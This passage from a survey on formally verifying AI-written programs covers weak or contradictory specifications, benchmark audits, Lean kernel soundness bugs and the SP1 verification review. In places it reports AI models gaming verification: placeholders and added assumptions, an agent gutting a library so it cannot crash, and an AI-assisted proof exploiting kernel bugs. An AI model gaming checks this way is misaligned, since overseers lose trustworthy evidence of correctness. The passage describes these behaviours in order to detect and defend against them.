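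The coverage figures are rough. A language model estimated them, and a similar judge agreed only moderately with five human raters (a correlation of 0.70 after calibration). Agents couldn't see which theorems the references contained, so they may have lost credit for stating different but useful ones. The references are also incomplete, since only about 57% of their theorems have full proofs.

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 are no longer the strongest models. Newer ones would probably prove more of their theorems, but it is less clear that they would choose better ones. When Sonnet 4.6 could use tools and read Lean's error messages, the share of its files that compiled rose from 31% to 100%, but its coverage stayed at about 0.10.

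## Where the specification comes from and how it is checked

On VeriBench, the theorems the agents wrote covered little of what the human-reviewed theorems covered. A prover does not detect such gaps, so a wrong program can pass verification if its specification is mistaken.

Suppose the specification for the largest element omits its second clause, which requires the result to be in the array, and keeps only r ≥ a[i] for every i. The candidate that starts from 0 now has a valid proof. It is enough to use the invariant that 0 ≤ i ≤ n and m is at least as large as every element before position i. This invariant is true on entry, is preserved by each pass, and implies the specification at exit. Dafny would accept the program, even though it still returns 0 on [−5, −2, −9].

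### How a specification can be wrong

A specification is too weak if it allows a wrong result and too strong if it rules out a correct program. For example, suppose the user wants any position where the largest element occurs, but the specification requires the first. The prover will then reject a correct program that returns the last.

The effect is reversed for preconditions, because a stronger precondition lets the program assume more. If the running example's precondition also required every element to be at least 0, the candidate that starts from 0 would have a valid proof even with both clauses of the postcondition. *FCP* (Shashank, 2026) describes a similar error in properties written for a hardware queue. The documentation told the sender not to add items while the queue was full. A model treated this rule as an assumption, which made two of its properties vacuous, so proving them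 showed nothing about the design.

A specification can also contradict itself. For example, no program can return a result that is larger than every element and also equal to one of them. A user will probably notice this mistake because no program verifies. A contradictory precondition, such as n ≥ 1 and n = 0, is harder to notice because every program verifies.

Finally, a specification can be precise and consistent but follow a different reading of the request from the one the user intended. "Return the largest element" leaves open what should happen with an empty array. One person might exclude empty arrays by requiring n ≥ 1, and another might require the program to return 0. Both are reasonable, and a proof can't show which one the user meant.

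### Checking specifications against known answers

The simplest check uses examples with known answers, as ATLAS does. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) supplies such examples for all 189 of its Lean tasks. The median task has 5 positive tests, which the specification should accept, and 12 negative tests, which it should reject. One task is to remove the element at a given index. For [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and index 2, the right result is [1, 2, 4, 5]. The negative tests include [1, 2, 4], which has the wrong length, [2, 2, 4, 5], which changes an element before the index, and [1, 2, 4, 4], which changes one after it. Each of these violates exactly one clause of the postcondition, so a specification without that clause would accept it.

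Verina scores a model-written specification by first trying to prove that it agrees with the human-written reference. According to Sosso and colleagues, this attempt is rarely conclusive, so the score usually depends on tests and randomly generated cases. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 wrote an adequate specification for 52.3% of the tasks in one attempt, correct code for 72.6%, and a valid proof for 4.9%. EasyProver has since settled every Verina theorem, but it was given the specifications.

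In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write Rocq specifications for the 164 HumanEval problems, given the English description and a correct Python program for each. Gemini 3 Pro then had to prove that each specification accepted the right output on every positive test, about 756 per problem. The researchers also made small changes to the Python programs to produce ten wrong outputs per problem. A specification failed if Gemini could prove that it accepted any of them.

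Gemini's own specifications passed on 46 of the 164 problems (28.05%), the best result, while DeepSeek-V3.1's passed on two (1.22%). The researchers also wrote specifications for all 164 problems by hand, but only 50 of these passed all the positive tests with Gemini as the prover. By this measure, Gemini was almost as good as the experts. Many of the failures probably occurred because Gemini could not find a proof, but the score does not separate these from failures caused by a wrong specification.

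Yang and colleagues identify invalid syntax as the first bottleneck. It eliminated 36 of Gemini's specifications, but another 54 passed the first test and then failed a later one. The wrong outputs eliminated no further specifications from any model. The specifications may have been strong enough, but Gemini attempted a proof only when it had already judged that a specification accepted a wrong output, so it may have missed some weak ones.

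### Mutated programs and random inputs

Another way to find a weak specification is to change a program slightly and see whether it still verifies. If it does, the specification may not constrain the part that changed. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) presents a tool that makes 40 kinds of changes to Dafny programs and runs it on 794 of them. Manual inspection of some changed programs that still verified revealed five weak specifications, on average one per 241 lines of code.

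A changed program may also verify because the change has no effect. *DafnyCert* (2026) therefore requires an allowed input on which the original and changed programs give different outputs. In the running example, changing `m := a[0]` to `m := 0` produces the wrong candidate. This candidate verifies if the specification lacks its second clause, and its output differs from the original program's on [−5, −2, −9]. But a different output doesn't always mean that the specification is too weak, because some tasks have several right answers.

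This kind of check can also miss a weak specification. If someone deletes the second clause from the postcondition but leaves the matching loop invariant in place, Dafny still rejects the candidate that starts from 0, because that invariant is false on entry to the loop. A model that writes a new program with its own invariants could still exploit the missing clause.

Property-based testing uses many generated inputs instead of hand-picked ones. It can check an executable specification by running it on random inputs and outputs, looking for wrong outputs that the specification accepts or valid inputs for which it accepts no output. Sosso and colleagues report that an earlier study used this method on the 161 reference specifications in Clever and flagged 18, of which 16 had postconditions that were too weak. Their own audit found 80 faulty references, so random testing probably missed most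 of them.

These checks reintroduce the limits of testing into a proof-based system, because they compare the specification with the intended behaviour only on selected inputs.

### Comparing code, specification and description

Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, look for errors by comparing three accounts of the same program: the code, its formal annotations and its docstring, a short description in English. Clover checks each pair in both directions, which makes six checks. In one, Dafny verifies the code against the annotations. In each of the other five, GPT-4 receives one of the three, writes a new version of another from it, and Clover compares the new version with the original:

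- It compares two programs by running them on sample inputs.
- It compares two sets of annotations by asking Dafny to prove that they are equivalent.
- It compares two docstrings by asking GPT-4 whether they describe the same behaviour.

Sun and colleagues' worked example is a method that finds the largest element of an array. Given only the docstring, GPT-4 wrote both clauses of the postcondition, and Dafny proved them equivalent to the originals. If the original had lacked the second clause, this check would have failed, because only the new annotations would forbid returning 8 for [3, 7, 2]. Generating code from the weak annotations might not have revealed the problem, because GPT-4 could still guess that the task is to find the maximum and write the usual program, even though Clover hides the method's name.

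Clover accepted 87% of the correct examples in a small set of textbook programs and none of the deliberately incorrect ones. It also found six incorrect programs in the existing human-written dataset MBPP-DFY-50. But only the two comparisons that use Dafny are exact. The others rely on sample inputs or on consistency among GPT-4's outputs, much as CodeT relies on agreement between generated programs and tests. Clover also assumes that the docstring is precise. If the code, annotations and docstring all contain the same misunderstanding, all six checks can pass.

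### Clever and its audit

Clever uses a stricter test. Its 161 tasks come from HumanEval, and each includes a human-written reference specification in Lean. The model must:

1. Write its own specification from the English description.
2. Prove that it is equivalent to the reference.
3. Write a program.
4. Prove that the program meets the reference.

In the original evaluation, with a limit of ten minutes, the best systems completed all four steps on one task.

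Sosso and colleagues repeated the evaluation with three newer agents, which had more time and better tools. The table gives the number of tasks out of 161, counting specifications from two runs with different prompts.

| Agent and model | Specification equivalent to the reference | Program verified against the reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 62 | 104 | 55 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 60 | 105 | 56 |
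| OpenHands, Kimi K2.5 | 46 | 77 | 35 |

A further run, in which Claude could write several specifications for a task, raised its final score from 55 to 59.

These scores are far above the original one, but the agents still failed on most tasks, mainly because of faulty references rather than the difficulty of the equivalence proofs. In its first run, Claude proved 59 of its specifications equivalent to the reference and argued in 66 other cases that the reference was wrong. After combining Claude's runs and inspecting its arguments, the researchers identified 80 faulty references, which Clever's creators accepted as faulty. GPT-5.4 and Kimi played no part in these judgements, but between them they also found fault with nearly all the same tasks.

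Of the 80 faulty references, 48 expressed a condition incorrectly in Lean. The most common mistake, in 15 tasks, was confusing "and" with "implies". In the running example, "n ≥ 1 implies that r is the largest element" places no requirement on empty arrays. Replacing "implies" with "and" makes the condition false for an empty array whatever the program returns, so no program can satisfy it on every array. In another 12 tasks, missing brackets changed the meaning, because Lean groups "and" more tightly than "implies".

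In 21 tasks, the reference specified something different from the English description. One reference required the smallest prime instead of the largest, and another described decrypting a text instead of encrypting it.

Attempts to verify programs exposed only about half of the faulty tasks. Claude verified programs for 34 of the 81 tasks with a faulty reference or supporting definition. Some of those programs may still do what the English description asks, but their proofs do not establish that. Claude succeeded on 13 of the 17 tasks where the error appeared to weaken the specification, and on 21 of the other 64. Errors that weaken a specification are more dangerous because a weak specification is easy to satisfy and the prover reports no problem.

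The equivalence test also rejected defensible specifications. On 13 tasks, the reference was sound, but the agents had interpreted the task in another reasonable way. On two of these, the reference ignored the order of the output list, whereas the agents required it to match the order of the input. Generating more candidates helped little. Claude wrote 290 specifications for 105 tasks, trying to cover every reasonable reading, but only 15 of them, on 11 tasks, proved equivalent to the reference.

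A successful equivalence proof does not guarantee a useful specification either. Clever's theorem requires that any program that meets one specification on all inputs also meets the other. This is trivially true when no program can meet either of them, and Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues recommend also verifying a program against each specification, which would show that both can be met.

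When Claude could verify programs against its own specifications, it succeeded on 151 of the 161 tasks, counting every specification judged to be a valid reading. This suggests that Claude could write most of the programs and proofs. It is weaker evidence about the specifications, because Claude itself judged which ones were valid. The researchers inspected its work, but Clever's creators reviewed only the findings about the benchmark.

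### Writing the code and specification together

In ordinary use there is no reference specification. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) imitate this situation in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* with 400 tasks, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. A model receives a request in English, writes a specification, and then writes a program to meet it. A verifier for the programming language checks the program against the model's own specification.

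A separate check compares this specification with a hidden, hand-written list of requirements. A requirement on the result counts as covered if the model's clauses imply it. For preconditions, the listed requirements must imply the model's clauses, so that the model gets no credit for excluding valid inputs. The check uses fixed rules and an SMT solver rather than a language model as a judge. A contradictory postcondition would imply every requirement on the list, but the program would then fail verification.

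The table gives averages over four models and the four languages, rounded to whole percentages.

| Method | Requirements covered | Programs verified | Verified with all requirements covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specification and one program | 72 | 71 | 44 |
| Repair of the program after failed verification | 72 | 80 | 47 |
| More careful writing of the specification | 78 | 66 | 46 |
| Both (CodeNova) | 78 | 76 | 49 |

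With the simplest method, well over a third of the verified programs had a specification that missed part of the request. Repair left the specification unchanged, so it mostly increased the number of verified programs. With DeepSeek V3.2 on the C tasks, repair raised that number from 34 to 60, but the number whose specification also covered every requirement rose only from 8 to 11.

CodeNova, Qian and colleagues' own method, has the model list the requirements in the request and then translate them into a specification. This improved coverage, but fewer programs passed verification before repair. For Kimi-K2.7-Code in Rust, the number fell from 91 to 60. The model's specifications may have been unnecessarily complicated or too strong. The difficulty of proving more complete specifications can't be the main reason for the drop, because 93 of the same system's Rust programs passed verification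 when the researchers gave it hand-written specifications. Claude Sonnet 5 with CodeNova had the best overall result, meeting both conditions on 65.5% of the tasks.

In *From Natural Language to Verified C*, Wang and Sun (2026) describe VeriGen-C, which coordinates the code and specification more closely. They argue that a model should not write the two separately, because the program may hide information that the proof needs. Their example is finding the first position of a value in an array. The verifier timed out on a correct program that moved a pointer through the array and returned as soon as it found the value. It verified a version with an explicit index and a result variable, because the invariants could refer to both.

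VeriGen-C writes C code in a style that suits the verifier, then writes a specification that refers to the code's variables. If the proof fails, it first tries to repair the specification and invariants, and may later revise the code. These repairs can gradually weaken the specification, so a final check compares the clauses of each verified specification with the request and rejects specifications that cover only matters such as memory safety or the range of the result.

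With GPT-5.4, VeriGen-C produced verified programs for 95 of the 164 tasks in a C version of HumanEval, and 73 of these passed the final check. With one attempt per task, the same model produced nine that passed. Across all three benchmarks, the final check rejected 51 of 298 verified programs. An expert who reviewed all 298 agreed with 290 of the check's decisions, but also found that four accepted specifications contradicted the request. A program can count as a success even if its specification covers only part of the request, such as one branch of the required behaviour, so the success figures are not comparable with Qian and colleagues' figures for full coverage.

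### Independent readings of the same request

Writing the code and specification together may make proofs easier, but it also makes both more likely to contain the same mistake. VeriGen-C writes the specification after the code and with access to it. If the code doesn't match the request, the specification may describe what the code does instead of what was requested. Wang and Sun do not test whether writing the two separately would prevent this. They compare only systems that produce both from the same request, and they base their case for joint generation on proof success.

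A system can partly separate the two concerns by fixing the precondition and postcondition first, then letting the model choose the program and loop invariants together. CodeNova does roughly this, although the same model writes both the specification and the program, and it has the specification as input when it writes the program.

Shashank tests whether independent specifications help. In his system, FCP (Formal Context Protocol), two copies of a model translate the request into formal conditions without seeing the code or each other's work. Solvers search for behaviour that one version allows and the other forbids. In a study of four hardware designs, all 45 disagreements between the two versions revealed a real error. When the versions agreed, they were right nine times and wrong twice.

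When the prover relied on one model's conditions, it approved 56 of 244 requirements that the designs violated. FCP approved none of them, but for correct designs it accepted only 31 of 104 formalised requirements without human review. Independence therefore reduced false accepts but required considerable human effort.

FCP did not catch misunderstandings shared by the specifications and the programs. In one of ten programming tasks, a gift card had a $500 limit, and a load of $100 or more earned a $5 bonus. The request called for an error if a load would take the card over the limit, but did not make clear whether the bonus counted. Read literally, it allowed a load of $495.01 onto an empty card, even though the bonus would then take the balance over the limit. Both independent specifications and all three models' programs counted the bonus and rejected the load. FCP therefore approved all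 three programs, although they violated the intended specification.

Across all ten tasks, only these three of the 33 violations passed FCP, while all 33 passed the models' own tests. Each task contained a planted contradiction, so the figures do not measure how often this happens with ordinary requests. All the specifications and programs came from Claude models. Models from different companies might make fewer identical choices, but Shashank did not test this.

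He later added a third specification writer and told it to choose an interpretation that the first two had not. This eliminated the three false approvals but also withheld 12 of the 87 correct ones. A revised rule withheld only three correct approvals. Since he designed both rules after seeing the failures, their performance on new tasks is uncertain.

### Asking the user

Disagreement between specifications is most useful when it leads to a question that the user can answer. Shashank gives the example of an online shop where shipping is free from $50 and adding an item must never reduce the total charge. If shipping otherwise costs $4.99, adding a one-cent item to a $49.99 order reduces the total from $54.98 to $50, so no program can follow both rules as written. Three models detected the conflict, but each resolved it differently and then wrote tests that its own program passed.

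FCP found the conflicting pair of purchases before any code existed. It generated questions about which rule should take priority, whether the $50 referred to the price before or after discounts, and how to round half a cent. A user can answer such questions without reading a formal specification, and the answers apply to every later program for the same request.

However, the number of questions can be a burden. When FCP reviewed the gift-card request using one model's program, it approved seven requirements and generated 24 questions. Formal analysis may also be unnecessary for finding simple ambiguities. Shashank tested 60 rewritten HumanEval requests that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. FCP completed reviews of 53 and generated a question backed by a solver's result for 34. The same model without FCP, prompted only to ask questions before coding, generated questions for 56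 of the 60 and for only one of the 20 original requests.

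## How an accepted proof can mislead

Even when the specification is right, a prover can accept a wrong program. The prover may be allowed to skip parts of the proof, or it may have a bug. A valid proof may also be about a slightly different program from the one that runs. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a checked proof to guarantee that the running program is correct.

### Missing proofs and added assumptions

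Provers let users leave gaps in unfinished proofs. Lean has the placeholder `sorry`, and Dafny and Verus have an `assume` statement, which the verifier treats as true without proof. In the running example, suppose a model writes code that sets m to 0, then adds the assumption that some element of the array equals m. The verifier can prove every remaining condition, although the program still returns 0 on [−5, −2, −9]. An axiom is a similar assumption that any theorem in a project can use. If it contradicts the rest of the logic, users can prove anything from it.

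A script can search a file for these words, but the gap may be in a different file. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean's editor puts check marks next to a finished theorem even if a lemma it depends on is unfinished. The command `#print axioms` finds such gaps by listing every axiom that a proof uses, directly or through other theorems. A missing proof appears in the list as `sorryAx`. An ordinary Lean proof depends on at most three standard axioms. The list also shows whether a proof relies on the unchecked result of compiled code, in which case the reader must trust the compiler too.

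In a discussion among Lean users, Jason Rute (2025) warned against relying on this command alone, because it is part of the user interface and may have bugs. The list of axioms can also change even if the theorem stays the same. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem about even numbers that uses two axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and three in 4.36.0, because the newer version finds a different library proof for one step.

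The manual recommends a stricter tool, comparator, for proofs that might be dishonest, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. A trusted person writes the theorem statement in one file, and the model submits its proof in another. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, exports the proof and checks it outside the sandbox. It confirms that the two statements and all the definitions they use match, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. Comparing the definitions is important because Lean's syntax is very flexible. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a file can redefine the natural numbers and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

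None of these audits detects a bad assumption in the theorem statement. For example, a theorem with a contradictory precondition can have a valid proof and a normal list of axioms.

### The Lean kernel bug of July 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, written with AI assistance, that seemed to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The file contained no placeholders and Lean's kernel accepted it, but the proof worked only because of a bug in the kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of "false", from which any statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after his report.

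*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the bug to nested inductive types. An inductive type is a data type defined by the ways of building its members. It is nested if it refers to itself inside another type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles a nested type by generating a simpler auxiliary type. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its data used, this step dropped the parameter, and the kernel never checked the value the file had given for it.

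Lean's ordinary front end does check it, so a person or model writing normal Lean code would not trigger the bug by accident. Kumar's file used metaprogramming, code that constructs other Lean code, to send the definition directly to the kernel. Some users suggested restricting metaprogramming, but de Moura rejected this because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files by hand. The kernel has to reject bad definitions wherever they come from.

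The file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust. Nanoda did check the parameter that Lean left unchecked, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof put an expression there that this bug let through. Nanoda's developer had fixed the bug a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda bug report. The official release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), confirm that the Lean kernel bug could be exploited even through comparator and advise users to update nanoda as well.

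Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug that month with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the bug could be exploited only if malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect comparator. After the Collatz file appeared, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI helped search the kernel with a model specialised in cybersecurity. The search found more programming mistakes, none of which were in nanoda, and the developers fixed them all.

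Software around the kernel can also mislead users. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes an error in one of Lean's basic string functions that made Lean show check marks next to a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The error affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and a security company found it while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

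### Independent and verified checkers

Lean stores each proof as an expression, so a different program can check it again. According to Comparator's documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, users who add nanoda no longer have to assume that Lean's kernel is correct, only that at least one of the two checkers is. Kumar's file shows how that weaker assumption can fail, though this took a different bug in each program and a proof that exploited both.

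Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, doubts that proofs are worth storing. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) compares storing them to towing a spare car everywhere in case the first one breaks down. In the Collatz case, the backup failed too. He also argues that the systems that store proofs tend to put complicated features, such as inductive types and pattern matching, in the kernel, where a mistake can make the logic unsound. Isabelle builds these features outside the kernel from a few basic principles, which takes much more work but means that an error in them can't produce a false theorem.

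Lean's history gives some support to Paulson's second point. Mario Carneiro recalls that Lean's simpler kernel was partly a response to periodic news of soundness bugs in Rocq. Lean's kernel then had a bug in one of its more complicated features. But Paulson also wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda, an independent checker, caught every bug found in the deliberate search with Selsam. Nobody has reported a checker catching an invalid proof that people had been relying on, however.

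Another way to deal with bugs in checkers is to verify them. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's developers present con-leche, a kernel written in Lean with a proof that it is consistent. Claude models wrote both the kernel and the proof, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean development team. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche never accepts a proof of "false" if set theory is consistent.

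The theorem covers con-leche's source code, but not Lean's compiler or its runtime, the support software that compiled programs need. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust and prove that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would now go unnoticed only if it affected both languages in the same way. The argument is partly circular, since Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof. This would matter only if the consistency proof itself depended on a kernel bug, which seems unlikely for a proof written in good faith.

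Verified checking turned out to be fast. Con-leche checks all of mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel. Lean now includes four extra kernels, and one command runs them all on a project. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. However, de Moura acknowledges that the current way of exporting proofs to other kernels does not scale to the largest projects, some of which have over ten million lines.

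### When the proof concerns a different program

Even a proof checker with a perfect kernel confirms only that a theorem follows from its assumptions. The theorem is about a mathematical description of a program, and that description may differ from the software that people run.

A simple example is lean-zip, a Lean version of the zlib compression library that AI agents wrote and proved correct. Slides by de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, described the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." Gopinathan then tested the program, as he describes in kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers*. He found no errors in the verified code but two bugs outside it. One was in a part that had no specification, and it let an attacker make the program stop working. The other was a memory error in Lean's C++ runtime, which every compiled Lean program uses.

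Concurrency can also make a proof's description of a program wrong. The proof for the largest-element program assumes that nothing else changes the array while the loop runs. Suppose the program has already examined the 3 in [3, 7, 2] when another thread changes it to 9. The program returns 7, although the array now contains 9. The proof is still valid, but its assumption no longer holds. Proofs about input and output need similar assumptions, for example that a file contains what the operating system reports. Every proof also assumes that the processor executes instructions correctly.

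### The SP1 verification

SP1 Hypercube, made by Succinct Labs, runs programs written for RISC-V processors and produces a cryptographic certificate that they ran correctly. Anyone can check the certificate without rerunning the program, which makes such systems useful for blockchains like Ethereum. SP1 records each executed instruction as a row of numbers, and the certificate shows that every row satisfies a set of equations called constraints. If the constraints were too loose, someone could produce a valid certificate for a wrong computation.

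In October 2025, Succinct and the security company Nethermind announced that they had used Lean to verify all 62 instructions in SP1's core against the official RISC-V specification. Gunton reviewed this work for the Ethereum Foundation in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (2026) and found complete, correct theorems for 51 of the 62 instructions.

| Kind of instruction | Announced | Complete and correct | What was wrong with the rest |
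|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | One theorem had contradictory assumptions |
| Control flow | 10 | 7 | One theorem left out valid inputs, and two instructions had no theorem |
| Memory | 11 | 4 | Six theorems had unfinished proofs, four of them also with the wrong specification, and one instruction had no theorem |

Each of the 51 theorems covers a single step. If a row satisfies the constraints and matches the machine's state before the instruction, the state afterwards is the one RISC-V requires. Extending this to a whole program also requires trusting the parts of SP1 that connect the steps and keep memory consistent. The announcement listed these parts as unverified, along with the tools that translated SP1's constraints and the RISC-V specification into Lean. The published proofs don't record which version of SP1 the constraints came from, so a reader can't easily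 tell whether the proofs apply to the version in use.

The proofs also rely on four added axioms. Two state that certain optional features are switched off. The other two state that a memory-permission check always succeeds, which Gunton considers true for SP1. The developers added these last two because evaluating the check's loop exceeded Lean's limits.

The bug in the review's title concerns JALR, the jump instruction that Fang and Xiong's agent also had to implement. JALR computes the jump address as a sum, and RISC-V sets the last bit of that sum to 0, so a sum of 1001 should lead to a jump to 1000. SP1 skipped this step and required the sum to be a multiple of 4, so it failed on 1001 even though 1000 is a valid address. The standard RISC-V test suite exposed the error. SP1 failed two of the 64 tests, one because of this bug and the other because it had never implemented the instruction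 being tested.

The JALR theorem was true despite this bug because it explicitly assumed that the sum was a multiple of 4. According to a comment in the code, this assumption still needed a proof. The verification was also meant to show only that SP1 accepts no wrong execution, not that it accepts every correct one. The bug made valid programs fail, so it was outside that scope. An attacker might still have used it to stop the system from producing certificates. Succinct fixed it in the next release.

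After this discovery, Alex Hicks had a language-model agent list every theorem's assumptions and conclusion and compare them with the RISC-V specification. In the theorem for SLTI, which compares a register with a constant, a copying mistake required the same number to be both 0 and 1, so the theorem was true of any implementation, even an incorrect one. Once Gunton's colleagues corrected the mistake, the intended theorem was easy to prove, which showed that SP1's implementation of SLTI was already correct. In four of the theorems about loading data from memory, the specification described loading one byte instead of two or four.

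Listing the axioms would have revealed the four additions and the six unfinished proofs. Someone had to read the theorem statements to find the contradictory assumptions and the wrong widths, because neither the list nor a second kernel would have revealed them.

### Speed, memory and secrets

A specification that covers only results does not limit time or memory, as AxDafny's verified contest solutions showed. For an array of 1,000 elements, a program that finds the largest by comparing every element with every other makes about a million comparisons, while a program that makes a single pass needs 999. Both meet the same specification. To rule out the slow program, the specification would have to limit the number of steps, and the prover would need a way to count them.

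Leaks are harder to specify. Suppose a function compares a guess with a secret password and returns "true" only if they match. If it stops at the first wrong character, its result is still correct, but it takes slightly longer when more of the opening characters are right. An attacker who measures these differences can work out the password character by character. No condition on a single run's result rules this out. The specification would have to compare two runs and require that they take the same time for any two secrets of the same length. Even then, the proof would depend on a model of timing that a compiler or processor might not follow.

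### Buzzard's four questions

Mathematicians who receive large AI-generated proofs face many of the same problems. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposes four questions to ask before believing that Lean has confirmed a result:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
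4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Checking that the formal statement matches the intended theorem can take the most human work. Buzzard cites an AI-written Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra. The file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines of code, about 5,600 of which contain definitions that affect the statement's meaning. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. He also looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code in October 2026. For about 38, the code did not state the corresponding paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

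The second question can be hard to answer, though it sounds trivial. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the proof only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Comparator largely automates answering the third question, once someone has written a trusted statement. Running several up-to-date kernels addresses the fourth. For a verified program, one should also ask whether the code that runs is the same code the proof covers. Buzzard, writing about pure mathematics, didn't need to ask this.

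### Is proof still better than testing?

Buzzard imagines a sceptic who concludes that a Lean check "doesn't tell us much at all", because of the kernel bug and models' tendency to game their goals. If a proof can be wrong for so many reasons, it might seem no more reliable than a good set of tests.

A wrong program can pass a test suite by accident, but to benefit from the July kernel bug, a program's proof had to construct an unusual definition and bypass Lean's normal checks. Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug unless someone asked it to. Models do take cruder shortcuts, as some did on AlgoVeri, but placeholders and added axioms are easy to find. Developers can also fix a kernel once and then recheck every existing proof, whereas each new program needs its own tests.

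The usual defence of proof is that the remaining assumptions are few, explicit and open to separate checking. Lean's manual lists the assumptions behind a comparator check in six short points, including the soundness of Lean's logic, the security of the sandbox and the absence of a bug shared by all the kernels. Different people can examine each one. The lean-zip bugs also fit this defence, because both were in places the proofs did not cover.

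SP1 fits it less well. Its theorems depended on four axioms and about ten kinds of further assumption, some of them specific to a single instruction. The assumption that hid the JALR bug was explicit, but it drew attention only after a test failed. The contradiction in SLTI was also visible in the published proofs, yet it stayed there for months. Explicit assumptions help only if someone checks them, and dozens of separate theorems are a lot to check. Gunton recommends stating the result in a few theorems about the whole system, rebuilding the proofs whenever the code changes, and having both a new human reviewer and an AI examine them before anyone announces the result. He also recommends continuing to run the ordinary tests.

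## Proofs about whole programs, their cost and their prospects

Gunton's advice to state a few theorems about a whole system would have been impractical for most software until recently, because proofs on that scale took experts years. In 2026, several groups had agents write them in weeks or months. Most of these proofs are about programs that already existed, so they show how much faster proofs can now be written, but not how well an agent can write a large new program together with its proof.

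### What seL4 and CompCert cost

seL4 is an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. Its proof, as Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain in *The proof is in the spec*, shows that the C code matches a formal specification on every input. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-QED* that the kernel took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. The original proof had about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 23 for each line of C.

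CompCert, a C compiler written and verified in Rocq, took less work. Its proof shows that the compiled program behaves as the source program does. The 2009 version took about three person-years and had about 42,000 lines, roughly three quarters of them proof. A compiler proof divides into small pieces, since one can prove that each language construct translates correctly and extend the result to whole programs by induction. In a kernel, most functions read and change shared data, so a proof about one function must account for the others.

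Even small proofs were slow to write by hand. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a Rocq proof that, in a blockchain design, every accepted transaction can pay at least its processing fee. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025. Category's developers would not be surprised if agents could now do over 95% of that work, but they have not tested this.

### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

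The largest of the new projects involves writing almost no specifications. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project, a collaboration with Theorem, a formal-methods company. Anthropic and Theorem took 123 open-source libraries that already had fuzz harnesses, which are short programs that receive a string of bytes and use it to call the library. Normally, a fuzzer runs the harness and checks for crashes. The two companies instead had Claude prove that the harness never crashes.

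OSS-Verify, the pipeline described by Lim and colleagues, compiles the library and the harness into one program for a RISC-V processor, adding checks that turn invalid memory accesses and other undefined behaviour into crashes. A script then combines this program with formal descriptions of the processor and of Linux processes to produce a theorem. The theorem states that the program ends normally for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, however the operating system responds and wherever it places the program's data in memory. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

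If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the script generates a new theorem for the patched program. An agent could exploit this by rewriting the library so that it does nothing and therefore cannot crash. To discourage this, the pipeline penalises patches and gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. It also logs every patch for an audit.

The project covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs. Some appear only on inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and the proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Nobody has to review the proofs, but readers still have to trust the harness, the theorem, the descriptions of RISC-V and Linux, Rocq, and the computer it runs on. They don't have to trust the compiler, because the proof is about the compiled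 program.

A proof that a program never crashes is much weaker than a proof of correctness. In the running example, suppose a harness builds an array from the input bytes and calls the largest-element function. The incorrect candidate, which starts from 0, would pass because it never crashes. The correct candidate reads a[0], so it would fail if the harness ever gave it an empty array. Some harnesses check more than crashes. For example, a harness for a compression library may compress the input, decompress it and stop with an error if the result differs from the original. The proof then also covers the property that decompression restores the input.

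### One sequence of calls

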